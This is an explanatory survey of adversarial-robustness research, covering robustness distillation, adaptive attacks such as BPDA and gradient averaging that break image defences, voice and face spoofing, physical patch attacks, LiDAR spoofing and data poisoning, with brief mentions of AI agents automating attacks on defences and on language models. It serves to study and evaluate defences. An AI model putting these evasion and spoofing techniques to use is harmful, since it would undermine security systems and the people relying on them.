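The student in the second row was trained without any perturbed images, yet it inherited most of its teacher's robustness. But robustness doesn't transfer reliably this way. A WideResNet teacher with 45.75% robust accuracy produced a student with only 5.46%, and on CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% produced one with 1.30%. Mixing in even a little of the hard-label loss, by lowering α from 1 to 0.95, cut the ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65%, while its clean accuracy rose to 91.58%.

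Temperature, by contrast, had little effect. When students learned from the robust ResNet-18 on clean images, their robust accuracy was 35.44% at a temperature of 1 and 38.65% at 100. In the original defensive distillation, nearly all the apparent protection depended on temperature.

ARD also lacks one advantage of defensive distillation, because the defender has to generate adversarial examples. Training a MobileNetV2 student took about 41 hours with either ARD or ordinary adversarial training, compared with 5 hours for distillation on clean images. A faster version of ARD also took 5 hours, but its robust accuracy was about 37%, compared with 50% for full ARD with the same teacher.

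### Robust soft labels

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) took the idea further in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*. Their method, RSLAD, replaces all hard labels with the robust teacher's probabilities. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean picture, both on that picture and on a perturbed version of it. PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the student's output furthest from those probabilities. The researchers kept the temperature at 1 because they found a higher one was no longer necessary.

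Zi and colleagues tested their student networks with AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student had a robust accuracy of 45.83% with standard PGD training, 49.23% with TRADES, 49.19% with ARD and 51.49% with RSLAD. ARD's advantage over TRADES disappeared for this network, although ARD kept a lead of about one point for MobileNetV2. They point out that TRADES is itself close to distillation, because it trains a network to match its own answers for clean pictures.

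They then changed only the source of the soft labels in the RSLAD procedure. The student's robust accuracy was 51.49% with labels from a robust teacher, 47.88% with labels softened by a fixed rule, and 42.87% with labels from an ordinary teacher. The last figure is lower than standard adversarial training achieves with hard labels, so soft labels clearly do not protect a model by themselves.

The student's robustness also depends on which of the teacher's answers it copies. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) compares RSLAD with a method in which the student copies the teacher's answers for perturbed pictures. When the teacher is an ordinary network, those answers are often wrong, and a student that relies mostly on them loses its robustness. Under RSLAD the student copies the teacher's answers for clean pictures, so it keeps some robustness even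 with an ordinary teacher. That robustness has to come from the student's own training on perturbed pictures.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) also describes adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to pass it on. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the approach to networks whose robustness can be proved.

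### A more robust teacher is not always a better one

The most robust teacher often does not produce the most robust student. Zi and colleagues paired the same ResNet-18 student with six teachers of different sizes. The student's robust accuracy rose with teacher size until the teacher was about 4.5 times as large as the student, then fell. They suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate.

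Size may not fully explain this. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that existing methods are highly sensitive to the choice of teacher, and that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training pictures that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these pictures, the student can match its answers only by memorising noise, which leads to robust overfitting. If the teacher is uncertain, the student has less reason to memorise and relies on features that also work on new pictures. In their experiments, the teacher's uncertainty on these pictures was a strong indicator of how robust the student would become. A defender choosing a teacher should therefore check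 this uncertainty as well as the teacher's own robust accuracy.

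## How do attackers get round adversarial training?

Adversarial training assumes that the attack used in training finds the worst change within the budget and that real attackers stay within that budget. Against a network trained with PGD, attackers usually gain only a few percentage points by searching better within the budget, but they gain far more by going outside it. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of 2020 classified 65.6% of pictures correctly under the kind of attack used in its training, but only 8.1% when the attacker could make large changes to a few pixels.

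### Searching harder inside the budget

An attacker who has the model's weights can take more steps than the trainer did, restart from many random points or use a different loss. Trainers usually stop after about ten steps because they have to attack every training picture repeatedly. An attacker may need only one picture that fools the model, and can run thousands of steps on it.

Attackers can also combine attacks. If one attack fools the network on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves the network with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. AutoAttack uses all of these ideas, yet it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only three percentage points.

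The drop is much larger when the attack used in training was weak. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because the encoding changes in jumps, ordinary PGD cannot get a useful gradient through it. The designers therefore wrote a substitute attack and trained the network against that. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of the usual size.

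Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reproduced the 80% accuracy using the designers' attack, then cut it to 30% with their own. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which doesn't use the encoding, kept 47%. Adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network had learned to resist only a weak attack.

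### Recovering a missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding and eight other defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All except one, a detection method, were presented as defences against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues got round six of these completely and the seventh partly.

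The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training was by far the stronger. The other, which trained on adversarial examples saved from an earlier network, kept only about 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit, though its designers had claimed little more than that.

Athalye and colleagues' main technique for attacking defences with no usable gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 has no effect, because both round to 0.4, so the gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real defence to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. The attacker can then use the gradient to tell whether raising or lowering the pixel's value should increase the loss. After a few steps the pixel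 passes 0.45, its rounded value jumps to 0.5, and the output changes.

These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps than usual. But it can work whenever the attacker finds a smooth function that roughly matches the original. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp.

Attackers get round randomised defences with a different technique, expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. One defence switched off a random selection of the network's units at each use, so a single gradient reflected only that selection. Averaging the gradient over ten selections at each step of the attack reduced accuracy to zero at the usual perturbation budget. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many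 more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline network.

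Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to get round the defences. Some designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that didn't reliably track whether the attack succeeded, so even the input with the highest loss might not produce a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues built simpler attacks than the designers had, usually plain gradient descent with a better loss. They sometimes switched to an attack that only queries the network when the gradient was hard to use.

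They also found that many other defences failed in the same way as thermometer encoding. Many papers reported that their defence worked best when combined with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Claims that an extra component strengthens adversarial training therefore deserve little trust until outsiders have attacked the combined defence. The problem has continued with newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that bypass defences for language models.

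### Signs of a bad evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur when an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to find a damaging change, so it has probably got stuck.
- Examples computed on another network do better than an attack that uses the defended network's own weights. Transferred examples cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' own attack left it at 80%.
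- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a large one.
- The network keeps some robustness when the budget is unlimited. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every picture the same shade of grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

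It is a weaker warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than a standard one. With plain PGD training, this is expected because attackers can already use the model's gradients and have little to adapt to. But if a defence relies on rounding, randomness or detection, it suggests that the designers have not found the weak point.

A defence can show none of these signs and still fail. But they are easy to check for, and Mądry and colleagues had checked for every one on Athalye and colleagues' list.

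### Changing the norm or the size of the change

Attackers can go outside the budget used in training, most simply by making larger changes. In the transfer experiments on digit networks, training at one budget protected far less well against changes twice as large.

Attackers can do more damage by changing the norm. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes in a picture. The usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to switch 12 of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 to every value adds up to 96, eight times as much, but it moves no single value by more than about 3% of the scale. Training on these small changes doesn't expose a network to large changes concentrated in a few values.

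Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single Lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested one of the best networks then available, which had trained only on L-infinity changes, against other types of change as well. Its robust accuracy was 65.6% in L-infinity, 66.9% in L2 with a budget of 0.5, and 8.1% in L1. On ImageNet, a network with 29.8% robust accuracy in L-infinity had none in L1. The networks' L-infinity scores are still valid for L-infinity attacks, but they are a poor guide to how well the networks resist an attacker who can make other types of change.

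### Training on several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train on all three kinds of change. The trainer can attack each picture once per norm and train on whichever version gives the highest loss, but this takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

Croce and Hein found a method that needs less computation, which they called E-AT. It attacks each batch of pictures in either L1 or L-infinity and never uses L2. For a linear classifier, if no allowed L1 or L-infinity change can alter the answer, no weighted average of an allowed L1 change and an allowed L-infinity change can either, because the combined change affects the score by the same weighted average of their separate effects. With the usual budgets, these averages include every change with an L2 norm up to about 0.6, which covers the L2 budget of 0.5. For neural networks this protection is only a conjecture,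 but the experiments support it.

The table gives their results for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The last column counts a picture only if the network withstands all three attacks on it.

| Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
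| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Worst of the three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| L1 or L-infinity (E-AT) | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

E-AT comes within two points of the method that needs more compute. It can also improve an existing network quickly. Three passes through the training data raised the large network's accuracy against all three attacks from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its L-infinity robustness by 11.3 points.

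*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reduced this conflict between norms a little. It trains the network to give similar probabilities for the L1 and L-infinity versions of a picture, using only pictures where the network already withstands one of the attacks. It also mixes in useful parts of ordinary training. Accuracy against all three attacks reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

These gains depend on the budgets the trainer chose. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5, a ResNet-18 trained with E-AT withstood all three attacks on only 25.5% of pictures, because L2 was now the strongest attack and E-AT never trains on it. Their own method withstood all three on 37.1%. *S2O* (2026) reports further improvement from adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. An attacker who can choose among three norms still beats the best CIFAR-10 network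 described here on nearly half of pictures.

### Changes that no norm describes well

A slight rotation or a shift in colour leaves an object easy to recognise but can change many pixels by far more than 8/255. Adversarial training on pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not cover these larger changes, so any protection against them is a side effect.

Croce and Hein tested adversarial training for side effects using artificial fog, snow and stretching, each adjusted to mislead the network. L-infinity training raised accuracy against stretching to 59.4%, from 0.2% for an ordinary network, but lowered accuracy against fog from 47.3% to 36.0%. It gave very little protection against changes to JPEG encoding, where accuracy was 5.1%.

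The L-infinity network withstood all eight unfamiliar attacks, including patches and altered borders, on 2.0% of pictures, while E-AT did so on 15.9%. Training on several norms therefore gives some protection against other changes, but an attacker who can try varied attacks still succeeds most of the time.

### AI agents that write attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because every defence needs its own analysis. AI agents have since begun to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation budget, and must produce altered pictures that fool the defended network. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures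 is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

The first agent, published in March 2025, worked through the same steps as a human expert. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran the defended network for 31 of the 51 defences, obtained a gradient for 22, completed an FGSM attack on 13 and extended the attack to many steps for 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a remedy. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, which hinders an attack but is not a real security measure. Attacking a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

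Carlini and colleagues reported in the conference version that, by July 2025, Claude Opus 4 had broken 30% of the published implementations and 79% of the simplified ones. A combination of agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively. Coding agents have become much better since then, so current ones can probably break more.

These scores mostly concern other kinds of defence. The benchmark includes only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. AutoAttack also leaves Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with just over half of its clean accuracy, so the network narrowly avoids counting as broken under the benchmark's definition.

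AI agents can now also invent attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes a system in which agents repeatedly wrote and tested attacks on language models without human help. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, so an adaptive attack no longer requires weeks of a specialist's work. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

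### Attackers who can only submit queries

Many attackers can't see a network's weights and receive only a label for each picture they submit. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10 in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). One, HopSkipJump, starts with a picture from the class the attacker wants and moves it gradually towards the original picture. In each round it finds the point where the label changes, submits slightly different pictures around that point to estimate a gradient, and takes a step.

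After 2,000 queries, the average L2 distance from the original was 1.43 for an ordinary network and 1.74 for an adversarially trained one. After 5,000, the distances were 0.41 and 0.75. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that adversarial training forces the attacker to make more queries or accept a more visible change. They report 100% success against both networks, but they counted any change up to an L2 distance of 3 as a success. That is six times the usual budget, so the result does not show that the attack defeats adversarial training within the usual budget.

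The operator can make query-based attacks harder by monitoring the queries. These attacks submit long runs of similar pictures, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a detector that compares each new picture with earlier suspicious ones. If the new picture is too similar to them, the system returns its second most likely label, which misleads the attacker without revealing the detection.

Putting a fixed detector in front of the adversarially trained network cut the HopSkipJump attack's success rate from 100% to 4%. An attacker who tuned the attack with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the success rate to 86%. When the detector also used reinforcement learning and both sides adapted at once, the attack succeeded between 1% and 12% of the time. The detector lowered accuracy on harmless queries by less than half a percentage point.

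Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack slower does not make a network more robust, because an adversarial example still exists even if finding it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is a good argument when the attacker has a copy of the network, but it has less force for an online service, where the operator can limit queries or charge for them. Such limits do little against an attacker who computes the example on another network and submits it once, and a detector that looks for runs of similar pictures won't find one in a single query.

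## Do these defences stop fake faces, voices and physical disguises?

Neither defence teaches a system to recognise a mask, a replayed recording or a deepfake video as fake. Adversarial training can still help protect detectors of such fakes against small computed changes to their inputs. It can also make a classifier resist printed patterns, such as adversarial eyeglass frames, if the classifier trains on similar ones. Defensive distillation seems to have no comparable evidence behind it, only a trade-press claim about fingerprint scanners.

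### Fakes that have no original

A perturbation budget does not cover a photograph held up to a camera because the photograph, like a mask, has no original to compare it with. Suppose a bank trains its face matcher adversarially with a budget of 8/255. The matcher learns to output "Alice" for every picture within 8/255 of a real picture of Alice, but it doesn't learn to reject a printed photograph of her. Because the print does show Alice, a more stable matcher might even accept it more readily. Defensive distillation doesn't help either, because soft labels indicate which people look alike, not whether a face is live.

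*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) classes presentation attacks as physical attacks. An injection attack instead bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into the software as if the camera had recorded it. Voice systems can be attacked in the same two ways, by playing a recording into a microphone or by sending synthetic speech directly down a phone line.

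Many attackers do this without calculating anything about the classifier. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that a US non-profit maintains, includes three examples:

- **Altered logos.** Criminals built web pages that imitated well-known brands in order to steal passwords, and changed the brands' logos by hand. This fooled the image classifier that looked for imitations, but other parts of the same security product still flagged the pages.
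- **Deepfake injection.** In a staged attack on mobile identity checks, a team from iProov, a face-verification company, used face-swapping software and fed the result to the app through a virtual camera. It got past both the face matching and the liveness checks.
- **ProKYC.** Criminals can buy this tool to open accounts under false names. It produces a fake identity document and a deepfake video of the supposed customer, which the buyer submits to the identity check of a service such as a cryptocurrency exchange.

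None of these attackers needed gradients, so hiding gradients would not have stopped them. The altered logos are the closest to adversarial examples because each began as a real logo, but a person redrawing a logo has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

### Detectors can be attacked too

A system needs a separate check to catch fakes. For faces, this is a liveness detector. A passive detector checks for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a mask or the pixel pattern of a screen, while an active one prompts the person to blink or turn their head. Voice systems use a spoofing detector, which checks for traces of synthesis or replay.

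Many of these detectors are themselves neural networks with two classes, real and fake, so an attacker can compute adversarial examples against them. An impostor has to fool the detector and the matcher with the same input. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) writes this as a search for the perturbation δ that minimises

L_match(x + δ, target speaker) + λ × L_detect(x + δ, genuine)

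Here x is a fake recording. The first term is low when the matcher identifies x as the target speaker, the second is low when the detector classifies x as genuine speech, and λ sets their relative weight.

Fooling speaker verification can conflict with evading spoofing detection. *Malacopula* (2024) describes an audio filter that made cloned voices more likely to fool three speaker-verification systems. But a spoofing detector easily caught the filtered recordings, and listeners rated them lower than the unfiltered fakes.

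Attacking the detector alone is much easier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built three voice-spoofing detectors modelled on strong entries in a 2019 contest. They used FGSM and PGD to alter each recording's spectrum, a record of the sound's energy at each pitch and moment, then turned the result back into sound.

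The table gives equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and a rate near 100% means the detector ranks most fakes as more genuine than real speech. The budgets are in log-spectrum units, so they can't be compared with pixel budgets.

| Detector | No attack | FGSM, budget 5 | PGD, budget 1 | PGD, budget 5 |
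|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LCNN | 3.9% | 48.5% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
| Small LCNN | 6.2% | 48.4% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| SENet | 6.1% | 51.6% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

Five listeners could not hear the changes. They compared 50 pairs, each containing an original recording and a version altered with PGD at the largest budget, and tried to pick the one that matched a reference. They were right 48.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Altered recordings made using one detector also fooled the others, and those made using the largest detector worked best.

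### Adversarial training for voice detectors

The same four researchers then tried adversarial training as a remedy in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They first trained two detectors normally, then continued training them on PGD examples with a budget of 5. Accuracy on attacked recordings rose from 48.32% to 92.40% for one detector and from 37.06% to 98.60% for the other.

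These results probably overstate the protection, because the attack looks weak. PGD with full access to an undefended two-class network should bring its accuracy close to zero, but the undefended detectors still classified 37% and 48% of recordings correctly. The year before, PGD with the same budget had almost reversed the rankings of similar detectors.

One possible reason is that the attack, as published, keeps a step only if it lowers the loss for the wrong class. After rejecting a step, the attack computes the gradient again at the same point and gets the same step, so it makes no further progress. The 2019 attack had no such rule and also restarted from five random points.

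The researchers also tried smoothing the spectrum of each recording before classification, with no extra training. This raised the undefended detectors' accuracy on attacked recordings to between 79% and 94%. But they assumed the attacker did not know about the smoothing. An attacker who knew could include it in the gradient calculation, much as Athalye and colleagues did with other defences that process the input.

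Adversarial training could weaken this kind of detector in particular, because it teaches a network to ignore faint changes, and a good fake may differ from real speech only in faint traces. If those traces are smaller than the perturbation budget, the detector could learn to ignore them.

In this experiment, adversarial training barely changed accuracy on unaltered recordings, which stayed at 99.99% for one detector and fell from 99.97% to 99.75% for the other. But the fakes in the training and test sets came from the same kinds of speech generator. Wu, Liu and colleagues chose the test set for that reason and left fakes from other generators to future work. The result is therefore little evidence of how adversarial training affects a detector's ability to catch fakes from a new voice-cloning tool.

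### Unfamiliar fake voices

ASVspoof, a series of public contests for voice-spoofing detectors, focuses mainly on unfamiliar fakes. The test set for the fifth edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), contained 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training data. Contributors had tuned their cloned voices against stand-in detectors. Seven of the 16 attacks also used one or both of two adversarial filters: Malacopula, which targets speaker verification, and Malafide, which targets the spoofing detector.

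Two detectors that had done well on data from earlier contests had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the contest's own data reached 8.6%. When the organisers allowed outside data and large pretrained speech models, the best entry reached 2.6%.

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also titled *ASVspoof 5*, analysed the results by type of attack. For entries trained only on the contest's data, adding the Malafide filter to one cloned voice made it much harder to detect, but the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an older system that joins together pieces of recorded speech. For entries that used outside data, adversarial attacks were still somewhat harder to detect than the rest on average, but the hardest single attack was YourTTS, a publicly available voice-cloning model, with no adversarial filter.

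So protecting a detector against computed perturbations would leave some of its worst weaknesses untouched. The summaries of the leading entries list added noise, echo and compression, large pre-trained speech models, and combinations of several detectors, but not adversarial training. This isn't strong evidence against the method, since more than half of the attacks in the contest were ordinary fakes and entrants had good reason to concentrate on those.

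Even the leading entries did much worse on other collections of recordings. Wang and colleagues retested four of the top five entries that had used outside data. The entries' equal error rates were 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample from the contest, 10.4% to 26.6% on sets from earlier contests, and 6.9% to 14.7% on recordings of celebrities and politicians from the internet.

Calculating an equal error rate also requires setting the threshold with the correct answers, which aren't available when a detector is in use. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the top-ranked entry with outside data accepted every fake. The scale of its scores was at fault, and a simple conversion fixed most of the problem. But a bank that installed the detector without checking the scale would have had no protection, despite the 2.6% error rate.

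### Printed glasses and stickers

Some physical disguises do depend on gradients, so adversarial training might seem better suited to them. The printed eyeglass frames mentioned earlier come from *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues. The attacker may aim for dodging, where the system fails to recognise the wearer, or impersonation, where it mistakes the wearer for a particular person.

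According to the technology news site Motherboard, a white male researcher wearing the glasses passed for the actress Milla Jovovich, and the glasses fooled Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, 90% of the time. Sharif and colleagues (2018) later worked on making such glasses less conspicuous and better at evading proposed defences.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested PGD training against this attack, using a network that recognised ten people with 98.94% accuracy. The frames covered 6.5% of each picture, or about 3,300 pixels, and the attacker could give those pixels any colour. The best PGD-trained network, with a budget of 8/255, was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks and less than 70% accurate on unaltered faces. Randomised smoothing did worse, with accuracy often falling to nearly zero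 under attack.

The results for stop signs with computed stickers were similar. Most PGD-trained networks did little or no better than the undefended one, and the best stayed below 50% accuracy under the stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing reached just over 60%.

The training did help against the kind of attack it covered. One of the face networks, trained with budgets that rose in stages to 16/255, kept 73.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, while the undefended network got every picture wrong. But as with L1 attacks on L-infinity networks, the training had not covered large changes to a small part of the picture.

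Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik did not test defensive distillation. They limited their comparison to defences that nobody had broken.

### Training on rectangles

Glasses and stickers have different shapes, but both cover part of the picture. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik therefore kept the adversarial training procedure and replaced the faint perturbation with a rectangle:

1. Slide a grey rectangle over the picture and find the position where it raises the loss most.
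2. Keep the rectangle there and use PGD to choose the colours inside it, with almost no limit on how far they can change.
3. Train the network on the covered picture with its correct label.

The first step is slow because the network has to classify the picture once for every position. A 7-by-7 square, for example, fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 676 places. In a faster version, the trainer tries only 10 positions for traffic signs and 30 for faces, chosen because the gradient is large there.

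After training with 7-by-7 squares, the traffic-sign network classified more than 90% of stop signs correctly under the sticker attack, or about 85% with the faster search. It still recognised every unaltered stop sign, but its overall accuracy across the 16 kinds of sign fell from 98.7% to about 95%.

For faces, the rectangles covered about 10% of the picture during training. The resulting network resisted the glasses far better than the PGD-trained networks did, even though eyeglass frames are not rectangular. It also resisted computed patches that covered 20% of the picture, so the protection extended to some shapes and sizes absent from training.

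This is good evidence that adversarial training can work against physical objects when the training examples resemble them. But the stop-sign test used only 40 pictures, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik also added the glasses and stickers to the pictures digitally. They argue that real objects would fool the model less often, because a printed pattern has to work from different angles. If so, their figures understate how well the defence works.

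Rectangle training still depends on most of the genuine picture remaining visible. If an attacker wears a full mask or shows the camera a photograph of someone else, the image contains none of the attacker's own face for the network to use.

### False signals aimed at a sensor

LiDAR, which many self-driving cars use to detect obstacles, has a similar problem. The sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can fire carefully timed laser pulses at the sensor so that it records points where there is no object. If the points are dense enough, the car's software may detect an obstacle and brake.

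Adversarial training that shifts each real point by a few centimetres doesn't prepare the classifier for a new cluster of points several metres away. A closer equivalent to rectangle training would add false clusters to the training data, using only the numbers and arrangements of points that an attacker's laser could produce.

A physical check may be more useful. A solid obstacle blocks the laser, so the sensor should receive few reflections from the area directly behind it. If the sensor still detects the road there, the obstacle is probably false. This check does not depend on the classifier's gradients, although an attacker who knew about it could try to place the false points where the check works poorly.

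### Can distillation help a fingerprint scanner spot fakes?

In a Security Boulevard article, Brad Fisher recommends defensive distillation for fingerprint scanners. Fisher is the chief executive of Lumenova AI, which sells software for managing AI risk and compliance. In his account, the first model produces soft labels "defined by a 95% probability" that a fingerprint matches the one on record. The second model learns from these labels which variations of an incomplete scan to accept, then acts as an additional filter. He says a scammer would have to fool both models, and the system could "easily spot spoofing attempts".

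There seems to be no published experiment behind the fingerprint claim. The article cites none, and neither does StrategicCIO360's *What You Need To Know About Machine-Learning Adversarial Attacks*, which contains almost the same text. DeepAI's *Defensive Distillation*, a reference page about the method, doesn't mention fingerprints. The idea may have come from Papernot and colleagues, who named biometric authentication among the systems that adversarial examples could threaten but ran no tests on biometric data.

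The description of the method is also wrong. Only the second network classifies new inputs, so an attacker does not have to fool two models, and no one sets the soft labels at 95%.

Even a correct version would have no obvious way to detect a fake finger, because a silicone mould copies the ridges that a matcher compares. If the first network learned only from genuine fingerprints, its soft labels would show which people's prints look alike, but not whether a print came from skin or silicone. Training the second network to accept more variations of a genuine print could also make it more likely to accept an imperfect mould.

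A manufacturer could instead train a liveness detector on real and fake fingers, then distil it. The distilled detector would be able to spot moulds because of the fake examples, and an ordinary detector trained on the same examples could spot them too. Distillation would also hide the gradient, but an attacker using a mould doesn't need it.

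## Can adversarial training rescue a model whose training data was poisoned to ruin its accuracy?

Adversarial training usually restores most of the accuracy lost when a poisoner slightly alters correctly labelled training pictures. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, ordinary networks trained on six such poisons scored between 9% and 61% on clean pictures, while adversarially trained ones scored between 83% and 87%. An ordinary network trained on clean data scored about 95%. The defence relies on the poisoner's changes being no larger than those allowed for in adversarial training, and some newer poisons weaken it even within that limit.

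### A shortcut to the correct label

An availability attack can ruin a model's accuracy without wrong labels. Suppose an attacker adds one faint random pattern to every frog picture in the training set, another to every truck picture, and so on for all ten classes. A network can then predict each label from the pattern, which is easier than learning what frogs and trucks look like. It does very well in training but poorly on new pictures, which don't contain the patterns.

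Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, with changes of at most 8/255. Accuracy on clean test pictures fell from 94.62% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing. The patterns took about six seconds to make. In a similar test, the patterns failed on one network design, DenseNet-121, so not every network learns the same shortcut.

Tao and colleagues call such poisons delusive. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several other names for them, including generalisation attacks and unlearnable examples.

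Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples" in 2021 for pictures with noise that lowers the loss. They ran PGD in reverse, changing each picture to make its label easier for a network to predict. They reasoned that a picture with almost no loss leaves the network almost nothing to learn.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite, using 250 steps of PGD to raise the loss of an already trained network while keeping the original labels. In one version, they altered every dog picture to have features that network associated with cats, but left the label as "dog". A new network trained on these pictures learned to associate cat features with the label "dog", and so classified clean pictures of cats as dogs.

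This explains how accuracy can fall below that of random guessing, as it did in Fowl and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where it fell to 6.25%. The network correctly classified 99.99% of its poisoned training pictures but only 6.16% of the clean originals. On ImageNet, the version of the attack that turned each class into another cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

The shortcut explanation may be incomplete. If the noise only offered an easy pattern, a simple linear classifier should fit the poisoned pictures much better than clean ones. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that such a classifier fit 48.04% of clean pictures and 99.98% of pictures with loss-lowering noise, but only 48.75% of pictures poisoned with noise built from a repeating rule.

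Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. They measured how much information a network's internal features for a poisoned picture contain about its features for the clean original. Accuracy tended to be lower when the poisoned features contained less of this information, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the poisons they tested.

### Poisoning as protection

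Much of this research treats the poisoner as the good side. Zhu and colleagues cite a company that collected more than three billion face images without permission to build a face-recognition system. If people could add invisible noise to their photographs before posting them, anyone who scraped the photographs and trained on them would get a poor model. Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, and a face-recognition network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. They also suggest that social media companies could use the method to stop competitors from training on their users' data.

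In this setting, the scraper uses adversarial training to get around the protection. The same mathematics applies in the usual security setting, where adversarial training protects an honest trainer from a saboteur.

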